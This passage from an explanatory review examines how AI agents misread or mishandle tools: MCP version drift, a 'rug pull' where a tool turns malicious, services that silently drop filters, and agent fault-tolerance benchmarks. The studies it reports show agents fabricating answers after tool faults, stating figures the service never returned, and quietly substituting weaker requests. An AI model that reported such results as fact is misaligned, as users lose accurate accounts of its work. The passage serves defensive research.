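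Researchers are still finding new disagreements of this kind. For PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), Kettle built an AI system that read 138 technical specifications and generated 30,000 ideas for attacks. It tried them on websites whose owners had authorised testing and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems, some belonging to banks and governments. In *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, Hughes (2026) adds that Kettle has released the source code and that the system produced its best results when Kettle chose which discoveries to pursue.

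Topcuoglu and colleagues propose a defence in which each server attaches a note to the request, recording the address, host name and length it actually used. The next server compares the note with its own reading and closes the connection if they differ, so the defence doesn't depend on finding every quirk. The team built this for five widely used proxy technologies. Servers that don't take part pass the note along, which weakens the protection but doesn't disrupt traffic. The scheme checks only for agreement, so two servers that make the same mistake will pass. But it does make each server's interpretation visible to the next, whereas the shop's agent reads `available` without telling anyone.

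Agent software has already had a flaw of this kind, in a Go library for building programs that communicate over MCP. According to OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), the library accepted a field named `Method` where the specification requires `method`. A security filter that looked for the exact name could let a message through unexamined, and the library would then act on it. The equivalent libraries for Python and TypeScript rejected such messages. The maintainers switched to a stricter parser, but according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Go-Sdk package*, that parser ignored invisible null characters at the end of a field's name, so it still accepted some incorrect names.

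### One call, two versions of a tool

Two components can also parse a message identically and still do different things with it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies how this happens to agents. A model reads a tool's description and schema, then forms a call with the tool's name and some arguments. The call may wait for a person's approval or for a lost connection to return. Other software then chooses which running copy of the tool will execute it. The call doesn't record which version of the tool the model saw.

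Their main example is the GitHub MCP Server, through which agents work with GitHub, a site where developers keep code in repositories. A repository can be public or private. Suppose a user asks an agent for a private repository called project-x. The agent sees version 1.4 of the tool, in which a repository is private unless the call says otherwise. It forms this call, and the user approves it:

`{"name": "project-x"}`

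While the call is waiting, the operators have problems with version 1.4 and go back to 1.3. That version accepts the same call but treats a missing `private` field as a request for a public repository. The user's code would become visible to everyone, even though the agent read the description correctly and the user approved exactly the call that ran. Kim and Kang confirmed both readings with the unmodified tool, recording the requests it produced instead of letting them create real repositories.

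If the call includes `private: true`, both versions keep the repository private. The simplest precaution is therefore to state every setting that matters, even when the default looks right. This does not always work. In Microsoft's equivalent tool for its Azure cloud service, one test version added an option to keep a new data store off the public internet, and made that the default. The previous version always enabled public access and did not read the option, so stating it explicitly would have no effect there.

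A strict program would not have exposed the change of default either. A programmer who read the version 1.4 documentation and left the field out would have written the same call, and version 1.3 would have accepted it without an error. The agent's tolerance does not cause this failure, but agents may encounter it more often because they form calls from whatever description they receive at the time, and because people increasingly put an approval step between the call and its execution.

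In other cases, a function's behavior changed but the description given to the model did not, so fetching the description again does not reveal the change. Kim and Kang compared two releases of a tool for Git, the program that tracks versions of code. In all three paired trials, the newer release rejected an argument that the older one wrongly treats as an instruction to write a file. DBHub, a tool for querying databases, has a read-only mode. In all five trials, version 0.22.2 let a certain command change the database in that mode, and version 0.22.6 refused it.

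These two changes were security fixes, and the calls were ones that a safe tool should refuse. Harm therefore requires both a return to the older release and a bad argument from the agent. A test with OpenClaw, an agent tool that keeps lists of tasks, needed no bad argument. The agent asked for the tasks in an empty session. After a reconnection, the same request reached a different session and returned one of its tasks in all three trials. The descriptions were identical here too.

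Kim and Kang tested whether a commercial product would keep a pending call after the call's meaning had changed. They built an artificial tool with an optional recipient. At first, a call that left out the recipient sent the result to a safe destination. A hosted OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, formed such a call, and OpenAI's Codex software held it for permission. During the wait, the tool switched its default to a protected destination and sent a notice that its definition had changed. Codex left the call unchanged. The test covered four ways of arranging the update, and all 12 held calls went to the protected destination.

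Six control calls, in which the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, went to the safe destination. Two more, under strict handling, stopped without doing anything. The failure occurred 12 out of 12 times with a tool designed to cause it, which shows that nothing on this route prevents it. This result can't be used to estimate how often ordinary updates cause the failure.

Common ways of running a service can produce the mix of versions needed for this error. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of the GitHub tool behind a proxy that chose among them at random. Every call formed for the new version that reached an old copy resulted in a request for a public repository. Always sending each agent to the same copy removed the mismatch. In another test, they replaced all the new copies with old ones while calls were waiting, using the standard update procedure of Kubernetes, a system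 that manages running software. Every waiting call then resulted in a request for a public repository.

### What schemas and signatures can catch

Every one of these calls passes schema validation, because the schemas for versions 1.3 and 1.4 both allow the `private` field to be absent. Validation does not detect that its absence now means something else. Being definite about input, as Sassaman and colleagues recommend, would not help, because both versions already identify exactly which fields the call contains.

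Making `private` a required field could have prevented the GitHub case, because no call could then have relied on a default. Adding that requirement later would be a breaking change, but calls without the field would at least fail visibly. The requirement would not help with the Git tool or DBHub, where the same arguments lead to different actions.

A client can also check whether the tool's description is still the one that somebody approved. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes the "rug pull", in which a provider deliberately changes a tool after users have come to trust it. In its hypothetical example, a user allows a program called Daily Wallpaper to fetch pictures from the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, without changing the version number, the provider alters the program to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds.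 MCP clients typically remember that the user approved a tool of that name, and do not check the full definition again before each use.

ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, adds signatures and version numbers to MCP. The provider signs each definition with a secret key, and the client uses a matching public key to check who issued it. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different hash. If the version number later changes, the client asks the user to approve the tool again. If the hash changes but the version number doesn't, the client also logs possible tampering before asking for approval.

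This would catch a description altered to mislead the model. It would also reveal the difference between versions 1.3 and 1.4 of the GitHub tool, as long as the client checked again after the wait. But in the wallpaper example, the provider changes what the program does and could leave its description alone, in which case a hash of the description would still match.

Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by letting the definition include a hash of the contract for the service behind the tool. The contract is a machine-readable account of the requests the service accepts. The hash catches changes to the contract, but a provider can change the code without changing the contract, much as DBHub was repaired without a change to its description. Limits on permissions may offer better protection here, if the user's own software enforces them and refuses access to the documents folder.

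A signature also proves only where a definition came from. Sassaman and colleagues warned in 2012 that authenticating the source of data does not replace checking the data, and a dishonest provider can sign a misleading definition. Even with honest providers, every corrected spelling mistake would require a new version and a new approval. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that repeated approvals must remain usable. People who see many harmless requests may well stop reading them, which would undo much of the benefit. The proposal is supported by a security analysis and prototype code, but not by trials of how users respond.

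### Tying a call to the version that shaped it

The most cautious way to handle waiting calls is exact pinning, which lets a call run only on the tool version whose description the model was given. This is safe, but every waiting call fails when that version goes out of service. Kim and Kang propose a less restrictive rule, formation-consistent dispatch, which allows a call to move to another version only if that version would do nothing beyond what the original approval covered.

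1. An expert writes a profile of one function, such as the one that creates repositories. The profile states which arrangement of source code it can analyse, which arguments it covers and which effects it considers.
2. For each official release, a program uses the profile to extract rules from the source code. For version 1.4, it finds that a missing `private` field means private, and for 1.3 that it means public. A second process repeats the extraction, and the results must match.
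3. When the model forms a call, the agent's software stores the description that the model saw, together with a signed record of the version behind it. The model does not see this record, and its call stays unchanged.
4. The software then sets limits for this particular call. It may create project-x at GitHub, for instance, and the result may be no more visible than private.
5. A verifier applies the rules for one possible substitute version to the call's actual arguments. If every effect falls within the limits, the record names that version as a permitted substitute.
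6. When the call is due to run, the gateway, a server that directs calls to tools, uses the original version if it is still in service. It may use the substitute only after the original has completely retired, with no unfinished or uncertain work left.
7. A last check, immediately before the tool acts, confirms that the running program and its configuration are the ones in the record. Otherwise the call stops.

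If neither version can run the call, the agent has to write a new call from the current description and get it approved if required.

Two conditions summarise the guarantee. The first concerns effects:

actual effects ⊆ calculated effects ⊆ permitted effects

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The verifier checks the right-hand part for each call, but the left-hand part is an assumption that holds only if the expert's profile covers everything relevant that the function can do. The other condition is that A(t), the set of versions allowed to run a call at time t, can lose members after the call is formed but never gain any.

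In Kim and Kang's method, losing contact with the original version is not enough to trigger a switch to the substitute. This prevents the kind of downgrade that POODLE exploited in browsers, where an attacker could force the use of an older protocol by blocking new connections. Kim and Kang compared their method with a simpler one that switched whenever the route to the original disappeared. In 20 trials in which the original still had work in progress, the simpler method switched every time and theirs never did.

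They also tested what the method saves. They formed and approved six calls under version 1.4 of the GitHub tool, three with `private: true` and three without the field. Then they retired version 1.4, leaving only version 1.3 to run the waiting calls.

| Rule | Calls with `private: true` | Calls without the field | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | None of 3 ran | None of 3 ran | 6 |
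| Refuse version 1.3 for all calls | None of 3 ran | None of 3 ran | 6 |
| Approve version 1.3 for all calls | All 3 ran, private | All 3 ran, public | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | All 3 ran, private | None of 3 ran | 3 |

Deciding on a whole release at once is too coarse, because the same release is safe for one call and unsafe for the other. The experiment shows this clearly, but its two calls were chosen to differ on exactly this point, so it is little evidence of how much effort deciding call by call would save in practice. That depends on how many calls are waiting when a version retires and how hard they are to approve again. Exact pinning may be enough for an agent that waits a few seconds for permission.

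Kim and Kang's system refuses to use version 1.5 for a waiting call if the certificate confirming that it is safe for that call arrives after the agent has formed the call. In their tests, a late certificate enabled none of three old calls, whereas three newly formed calls ran normally. This restriction reflects a choice about what approval means. Kim and Kang reason that the approval covered specific programs with specific configurations and access rights. They accept that an organisation could instead approve any future version that respects the limits, which would make the restriction unnecessary. Someone who approves a repository probably cares only whether it is private, while a security team that has inspected the program may care a great deal about which program runs.

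The profiles are the weakest part of the guarantee and probably take the most work. Kim and Kang wrote four, each for one function of one tool, and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles worked without modification on 29. In the other three, all releases of DBHub, the developers had moved code between files, so the system correctly referred them to a person. The releases clustered around known changes of behaviour, so the success rate may be different for other tools. When the team added unexpected file, network and process operations to the source code, a separate guard rejected all 12 additions. The guard detects new kinds of operation, but the profile is still needed to detect subtler changes in how existing operations behave.

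The extra checks took less than half a millisecond on a single machine. When three machines shared the records, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call, and under heavier load this setup completed about 63% as many requests as an unprotected system. These slowdowns matter little compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

Instructions to the model cannot replace these checks. In one control, Kim and Kang relied on prompts alone. The model stated the safe settings explicitly, but nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose schema the model had seen. The settings protected those calls against the known change of default, but would not have protected them against an unanticipated change.

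The automatic analysis also needs the tool's source code. GitHub publishes the code of its MCP server, but a shop that buys stock data from another company usually cannot see how that company's service interprets a missing field. The shop would have to rely on a reviewer's judgement that two versions are compatible, or on exact pinning, which works only if the company tells its customers which version is running.

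## Services that accept requests they do not understand

Many services ignore the parts of a request they do not recognise, answer the rest and return a success code. An agent using such a service can give a wrong answer without having tolerated any error itself. An ordinary program would get no error message either. How many errors an agent hides therefore depends partly on how many the service reports.

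### Four calls to one search service

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent four requests to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. The requests differed only in how two of the filters were written.

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

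The service uses `vp` for the rank and requires a comma in the company-size range. It returned status code 200 with no error field all four times. The request with `vice_president`, which the schema does not forbid, returned nobody, and a reader would conclude that companies of that size have no vice presidents. The request with a hyphen in the range returned exactly as many people as the one with no range, so the service must have discarded the filter. About 82% of the people in that result do not match the requested company size.

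Li and colleagues consider the discarded filter more dangerous than the empty result, because a careful reader may question a result of zero. Checking the replies against a schema would catch neither fault, because all four replies are correctly formed.

### Why services ignore what they do not recognise

This leniency is often deliberate. HL7, which publishes the widely used health data exchange standard FHIR, advises servers to ignore search parameters they do not know, because software between the client and server may add parameters that the client cannot control, and rejecting these would break valid searches. To compensate, the standard requires the server to send back the parameters it used. The client must check them, and can then filter the results itself or warn the user. A client may also ask for strict handling, but the server does not have to comply.

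In *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), a developer discussion on FHIR Chat, Chris Moesel objected that ignoring unsupported parameters is dangerous in healthcare. He thought a server should make it very clear when it cannot provide what the client asked for. HL7's rule does this, provided somebody reads the list. Like the fallback signal in TLS, the rule allows tolerance but requires the tolerant party to declare it.

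Other services give less indication that they have not understood a request. Microsoft's *query parameters*, a guide to the interface for its customers' email, calendars and user accounts, warns that unsupported parameters sometimes "fail silently". It advises callers to check the returned data to see whether a parameter had the desired effect. A caller who filters by company size may be able to do this if each record includes the size, but not if the service returns only a count.

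Kubernetes, the system for managing running software, gradually became stricter about unknown fields. Kubernetes' *KEP-2332* proposed silently removing them from certain stored objects, partly because a forgotten field might take effect after an upgrade. A later proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-2885* (2021), let each client choose whether the server should ignore unknown fields, warn about them or reject the request. Rejection was optional so that existing clients would keep working. According to Kubernetes (2023), if a client makes no choice, the request still succeeds but the client gets a warning.

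Developers of agent tools have run into the same problem. MCP's official TypeScript library silently dropped misspelled arguments and ran the tool without them, so abloomston (2025), a contributor on GitHub, proposed a strict option. It would be off by default, again to avoid breaking existing code. Developers of the ironmcp package, which rejects undeclared arguments, describe similar behaviour in the official PHP library.

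Services tolerate some kinds of malformed input more than others. *MCPGuard* (2026) tested 32 public MCP servers with malformed requests. All 32 accepted two malformed web addresses in the descriptive details that client and server exchange at the start. A third test, which requested data under a malformed identifier, needed a function that only 21 servers offered. Of these, 15 rejected the request outright, five looked for the data and reported that they could not find it, and one accepted the request.

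### Rules in the schema and rules in prose

Li and colleagues studied what predicts whether a service will reject a bad request, concentrating on where its owner had written down the rules. A validator can enforce a list of permitted values in the schema, but if the list appears only in the documentation, only the caller can apply it.

The study began with 2,501 public descriptions of interfaces, which contain 721,320 parameters. Beyond the basic type, only 15.2% of the parameters have any rule that a program can check, such as a list of values, a pattern or a numeric limit. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appears in prose but not in the schema.

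Not all of the remaining 85% of parameters are defective. A field for a person's name, for example, has to accept almost any text, so no list could cover it. The audit found that at most 2.4% of the public parameters had a set of allowed values, a format or a limit stated only in prose, although its search was deliberately cautious and probably missed some. The figure was up to 9.7% in a second collection of interfaces, which an intermediary offers to agents. Li and colleagues suggest that software often generates public descriptions from source code and copies the lists automatically, whereas people who write for agents tend to explain the values in a sentence.

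Tools on MCP seem to follow the second pattern. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines 1,856 of them and finds that 77% of parameter descriptions include a requirement in prose, though some of those requirements may also be in the schemas. Only 234 of the tools have an output schema, so for most of them a harness has no published description to check the reply against.

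To see what services do with bad values, Li and colleagues called commercial services from 27 companies through Monid, the intermediary that supplied their second collection. They compared three requests for each parameter:

1. a basic request without the parameter, which they sent twice to see whether the results were stable
2. the same request with a valid value
3. the same request with an altered value

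The alterations imitated what a language model might write, such as a synonym, a plural or a slightly wrong parameter name. If the altered value produced the same results as the valid one, the service had still applied the filter. If it produced the same results as the basic request, the service had dropped the filter. The team excluded parameters that made no difference even with a valid value. The service may always ignore some of these filters, so the true number of faults could be higher.

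The services understood 47 of the 219 altered values. Another 111 broke a rule in a schema, and all of these led to an error. The remaining 61 broke a rule stated only in prose. Of these, 44 led to a wrong result with a success code, and 17 led to an error.

Monid's validator helps explain this contrast. It checks requests against the schemas before forwarding them, and it produced 110 of the 111 errors. Those requests never reached the companies' own services, so the experiment does not show whether the services would have rejected them. Monid's checks show that any intermediary between the agent and the service can enforce a rule once it is in the schema. The validator's messages also named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values, which lets an agent correct its request. The 14 rejections from the companies gave only a general message about invalid input.

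All four researchers work for Monid. They disclose this and argue that their findings make the companies behind Monid look bad more than they make Monid look good. That is only partly reassuring, because the component that performs best in the experiment is Monid's own validator. However, the audit of public documents does not depend on Monid, and the team released a record of every call. The figure of 44 in 61 is a poor guide to services in general, because the sample covers cheap, read-only services and three companies account for more than half of the quiet faults in the breakdown by company.

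### What twelve models did

Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary requests, such as finding people who work in human resources. The search service has a department field whose description gives one example, `executive`. The field accepts at least 18 words, including `hr` and `it`, but the service returns no results for `human_resources`. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a word that the service did not recognise.

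The models did much better when the description listed a field's accepted words. On two such fields, only 9 of 178 attempts failed this way. In all 23 attempts where they were asked for people with "verified" email addresses, the models correctly used the service's word, `valid`. When the team then added the accepted department words to the schema as a list and changed nothing else, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

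The remedy for this fault is convincing, and the service's owner can apply it in one line. After a rename, it helps only if the list is current. An agent working from an old copy of the list would keep choosing the old word, and a validator using the same copy would approve it.

In a further experiment, the models saw the results of their calls and could try again before answering the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The model had tried another value in 11 of those (12%), without finding the right one. To find information security staff, one model tried `information security`, `security` and `cybersecurity`, but the accepted word was `it`. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that there were no people matching the request, usually without a caveat. In 12%, it gave a figure that the service had not returned, such as 120,000 people in human resources in the United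 States.

Li and colleagues count only a retry as detecting the failure, which seems too narrow. Most answers included some caveat, and in one it was that the department value might need to be different. That caveat pointed to the cause, but the model left the user to investigate with less information than it had. When the service returned real data, the models did not report the people as missing, so the empty results caused the false denials, rather than a general habit of overclaiming.

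### Fifteen research databases

Public scientific databases are lenient in the same way, with no commercial intermediary involved. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 of them. They asked each for a count with no filter, with the correct filter, and with two or three plausible but wrong filter names.

Ten databases ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. A chemist might notice that error, but the count from iNaturalist, which records sightings of plants and animals, was 18,185 instead of 11,212, and looks plausible. For half of the ten databases, the wrong count was at most about four times the correct one.

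Three databases also dropped a filter if its value contained a typing error, such as a malformed date. When a request exceeded their page limit, six returned fewer records than it specified and gave no error. Counting these faults and the mishandling of misnamed filters, 11 of the 15 databases failed quietly in some way. Only ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical trials, rejected wrong filter names but cut pages short. OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA rejected every mistake that the team tried, so strict checking is evidently practical for large public services.

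Dip and colleagues first tested agents without SilentGuard, their own safeguard, on nine of these databases, using documentation that gave one filter name slightly wrong. An agent whose documentation predates a rename faces much the same problem. Seven models with freely downloadable weights reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so in 57.8%. With correct documentation, the downloadable models were right 92.1% of the time and the GPT-5.6 versions were always right.

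Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited the whole path from database to agent for 15 databases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Each database connects to the agent through a wrapper, code that adapts the database's interface to the agent. In 198 test cases, they confirmed 91 failures by hand and traced 52 to the databases' interfaces, 25 to the wrappers and only a few to the agent.

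A wrapper can omit information that the database supplies. The wrapper for BV-BRC, which holds the genomes of bacteria and viruses, leaves out the scores that show how complete and uncontaminated a genome is, so an agent reading its output cannot know that the scores exist. A search of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries, and an agent may present the results as the full set. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent generally told the user about obvious errors, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

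The audit does not show how common such failures are. An AI model proposed the test cases by looking for inconsistencies in the documentation, and the team chose databases with known inconsistencies. The team also counts it as a failure when a database's website has a function that its interface lacks, though this may only stop an agent from doing a task, not mislead it. Because the tests targeted gaps in interfaces and wrappers, they would find fewer mistakes by the agent.

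### Whether the service or the agent hides the change

Suppose a shop's AI agent asks the stock service for kettles at the Leeds branch, but the service has renamed the filter `branch` to `store`. The service ignores the old name and returns kettles from every branch with status code 200. The agent tells a customer in Leeds that a kettle is in stock when the only one is in Bristol.

A strict program with `branch` written into its code would have sent the same request and accepted the same reply, as with the renamed search parameter in Tian Pan's essay, so the problem is that the service isn't strict. In the test by Dip and colleagues, such a program would have been wrong every time, because the test used only wrong names that the databases ignore. The GPT-5.6 models avoided the wrong count in about four runs out of ten, so a capable agent can handle this kind of fault better than the program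 it replaces.

A strict client would detect the rename if it checked its request against the service's current list of parameters, but not if it used an old copy. The client also cannot rely on an intermediary to make this check. Li and colleagues used Monid to send five services a parameter that was not declared in the schema. One call produced an error, and the other four returned normal results.

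The answer changes with the kind of rename and with how the service responds to it.

| Situation | Strict program written for the old interface | Agent | Missing strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service renames a filter and ignores the old name | Gets a success code and unfiltered results | Usually gets the same | The service's |
| The service renames a filter and rejects the old name | Stops with an error | May switch to another name and continue | The agent's, if it does not report the switch |
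| The service renames a status word in its reply | Stops at the unknown word | Interprets the word and continues | The agent's |
| The service returns nothing for a word it does not recognise | Sends a word that its programmer has tested | May send a synonym that the service does not accept | Both |

In the last row, the service is at fault because it should have rejected the unknown word, but using an agent adds risk. A fixed program would rarely send that word, because a programmer who tried `human_resources` would see zero results, look for the cause and write `hr` into the code. An agent composes a new request for each question and may guess again each time.

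Sometimes an agent guesses wrong because it does not know how a database processes a search. In the ToolUniverse audit, an agent looking for trials that had violated an American reporting law searched ClinicalTrials.gov for "FDAAA 801 violations". It found none because the correct search term was just "FDAAA 801". Agents also misread correct replies. An agent received a score of 500 from ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, and took it for a raw count. The score is a logarithmic measure of statistical significance, and 500 means a false-discovery estimate of 10⁻⁵⁰. Singh and colleagues attribute the error to the agent because no information it needed to interpret the score was missing from the database or its wrapper.

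An agent can also replace a request with a weaker one. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars on a site whose documentation describes the condition field as "used or new". In all 23 attempts, the models requested `used`, although the site also accepts `cpo`, its code for certified cars. The search returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. The documentation was incomplete, but the model changed the request, and only the model could have detected the change. Li and colleagues do not report whether the models told the user about it. Their three-way comparison cannot detect such a substitution, because the request is valid and the service carries it out correctly.

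Some models also fill in fields whose values they have no way to determine. When Li and colleagues showed models all 20 parameters of the search service, two filled at least one such field in every call, such as the marker for the next page of results, while five never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, which the documentation does not mention. The tasks needed three parameters, but the average call had 5.4 and the longest had 17. A lenient service may misinterpret or discard any additional value, so Li and colleagues advise toolmakers to show models fewer parameters.

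Retries can make matters worse. One model searched for engineers twice with the department `engineering`, which the service does not accept, and got no records. It then removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records of people in all kinds of jobs. If it had reported that number as the count of engineers, the error would have been entirely the agent's, because the service handled that call correctly.

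## What agents notice when a tool changes or fails

The tools that agents use change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the release histories of 515 MCP servers. Between the earliest and latest releases, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. In a separate check of servers on a hosting platform, 72.7% worked in the first week and 52.0% in the twelfth. Many of these servers are probably small, unmaintained projects, so paid services may last longer. The most common failures produced an explicit error message, which an agent can at least read.

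### Old tasks with updated tools

Liu and colleagues then tested how such changes affect agents. They prepared 201 tasks for 123 servers and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rewrite the servers' code in rounds. The rewrites imitated changes from the real release histories, such as added tools, new parameters and reworded descriptions, and were supposed to keep the original functions working. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original tools and again after three and five rounds of changes. Another model scored the results out of 10.

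After five rounds, GPT-5.4's task-completion score had fallen 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell 14.4%, from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost the same level but lost only about 5%. Planning errors and misreadings of tool output each rose by roughly a third in these three models, while badly formed tool calls did not increase significantly.

Each run began with the current tool descriptions, so no agent had an older version to unlearn. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle old tasks with updated tools, not how they react when a familiar tool changes. Liu and colleagues also checked the tasks by having an agent attempt them with the original tools, which may have favoured those tools. In a further check on 50 real historical versions, the same three models scored 12.3%, 11.7% and 4.1% lower than on current versions. Part of that drop may come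 from functions that the older versions lacked.

In one of their examples, an agent fails after a change that would not affect an ordinary program. A user asks for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepts either city names or station codes, and at first the agent passes the names and gets every train between the two cities. After an update, the tool's description mentions that another tool can look up the codes. The agent now looks up one code for each city, searches only between those two stations and presents an incomplete list. A program with the city names written into it would have kept working, because the tool still accepted them.

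Across the benchmark, adding tools lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average. Rewording descriptions lowered them by 0.81 points, and removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, reached a similar result with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 300 dialogues that each required one tool. Renaming the tool's parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, outdated examples in the description lowered it by 1.3, and adding one tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7. The model saw the new parameter names in the schema, so a rename seems to do little harm when the agent has the current definition. The risk is greater when the agent works from an old definition, as in the database tests by Dip and colleagues.

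Most of the errors were also easy for software to catch. In a second set of 200 tests with heavier changes, the model failed 45 that it had passed before. All 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls, which a validator can detect without interpreting the task. So were 20 of the 22 failures in the dialogues. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned the validator's error messages to the model for another attempt, accuracy in the heavier tests rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. Rerunning the model without those messages raised accuracy by only about two points.

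This repair is a form of tolerance. It gets the task done, but the tool's owner learns of the problem only if the harness records the validator's error. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that the repair could even hide an attack in which somebody adds a malicious look-alike tool, and they recommend checking where newly added tools come from.

### Loud and quiet faults

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails partway through a task. The 24 tasks ran in simulated environments, such as a file system, a travel booking service and a share-trading account. A layer of code between the agent and its tools could cause one fault per trial. Kraishan tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The models completed 1,920 trials, and Kraishan excluded 226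 in which the planned fault never occurred.

Three of the four faults were easy to notice. The tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a parameter name as unknown, as it would if the parameter had been renamed. The fourth was harder to notice because the call succeeded, but the layer changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list, or replaced a field.

| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended as in a normal run | Extra steps |
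|---|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Disappeared | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Rejected a parameter name | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and in 58.8% with a quiet one. The three loud faults call for different responses, but their detection rates are nearly identical, which suggests that agents react mainly to the error message. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows. For example, it might notice that a fuel reading exceeds the size of the tank, or that a list is shorter than it was a moment ago.

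Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be luck. If they would have raised false alarms at the same rate in the trials with quiet faults, the fault itself led them to report a problem in about 44% of the remaining trials, or (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8). This estimate is rough because there were only 24 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% runs from 45.7% to 71.2%. It also depends on a language model's judgements of whether agents had noticed a problem. The model didn't know which trials had a fault, and it agreed with a human on 86% of a sample.

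An ordinary program would have missed every quiet fault unless a programmer had added a test for implausible values, because a schema check accepts any number, even one that is 40% too high. A strict program stops at every loud fault, whereas the agents passed over roughly 9% of them, and in those cases their tolerance could hide an error.

### Recovery after a rename

Kraishan's experiment also offers some evidence in favour of tolerance. Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the environment, such as the files and bookings, with the state the same model left in a run without faults. The final states of two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because agents vary from run to run. After a rejected parameter name, the final states matched 59.2% of the time, a difference that may be due to chance. Timeouts and wrong values had similarly small effects. Only a missing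 tool clearly reduced the match rate, to 39.9%.

When a tool rejected a parameter, the agents still finished the task about as often as usual, but took roughly two extra steps. A strict program would have completed none of these tasks. The agents' ability to recover benefits a company whose suppliers often rename things.

But the simulated rename was easier to recover from than a real one. Each fault occurred only once, so an agent that repeated its original call would have succeeded, whereas after a real rename the old name keeps failing. The finding also depends somewhat on the statistical analysis, since the small drop after a rejected parameter became statistically significant when Kraishan adjusted for differences between models.

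Comparing final states can also miss a wrong answer. The quiet fault changed what the agent read but not the environment, so an agent could tell the user that an account held 1,400 dollars instead of 1,000, leave the account unchanged and still count as having recovered. Other tests also mark tasks as complete despite such errors. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which uses faults transcribed from real production incidents, corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the episodes where they could be tracked. About two thirds of those episodes still passed as complete.

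Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover. They recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they did not. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but this link weakened once Kraishan also adjusted for which model the agent used.

### Accepting bad data on first contact

Kraishan measured what agents noticed and whether they finished, while Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked whether the final answer was right. Their agents worked with real files and databases, a local web server and a command shell. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and could be solved another way if the main route failed. Kaynar and colleagues injected nine kinds of fault, some temporary and some lasting, in 2,100 runs.

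The agents gave the correct answer in 45.6% of these runs and fabricated one in 17.3%. The remaining 37.1% were honest failures, in which the agent said that the data were unavailable, stated no result or gave no answer. This definition of honesty is generous, since it includes agents that ran out of steps.

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cut short | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
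| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

Fabrication was most common when a tool returned only part of the data. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. By contrast, when the tool denied access, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure.

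The 38.3% for shortened data is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues kept those runs in the total.

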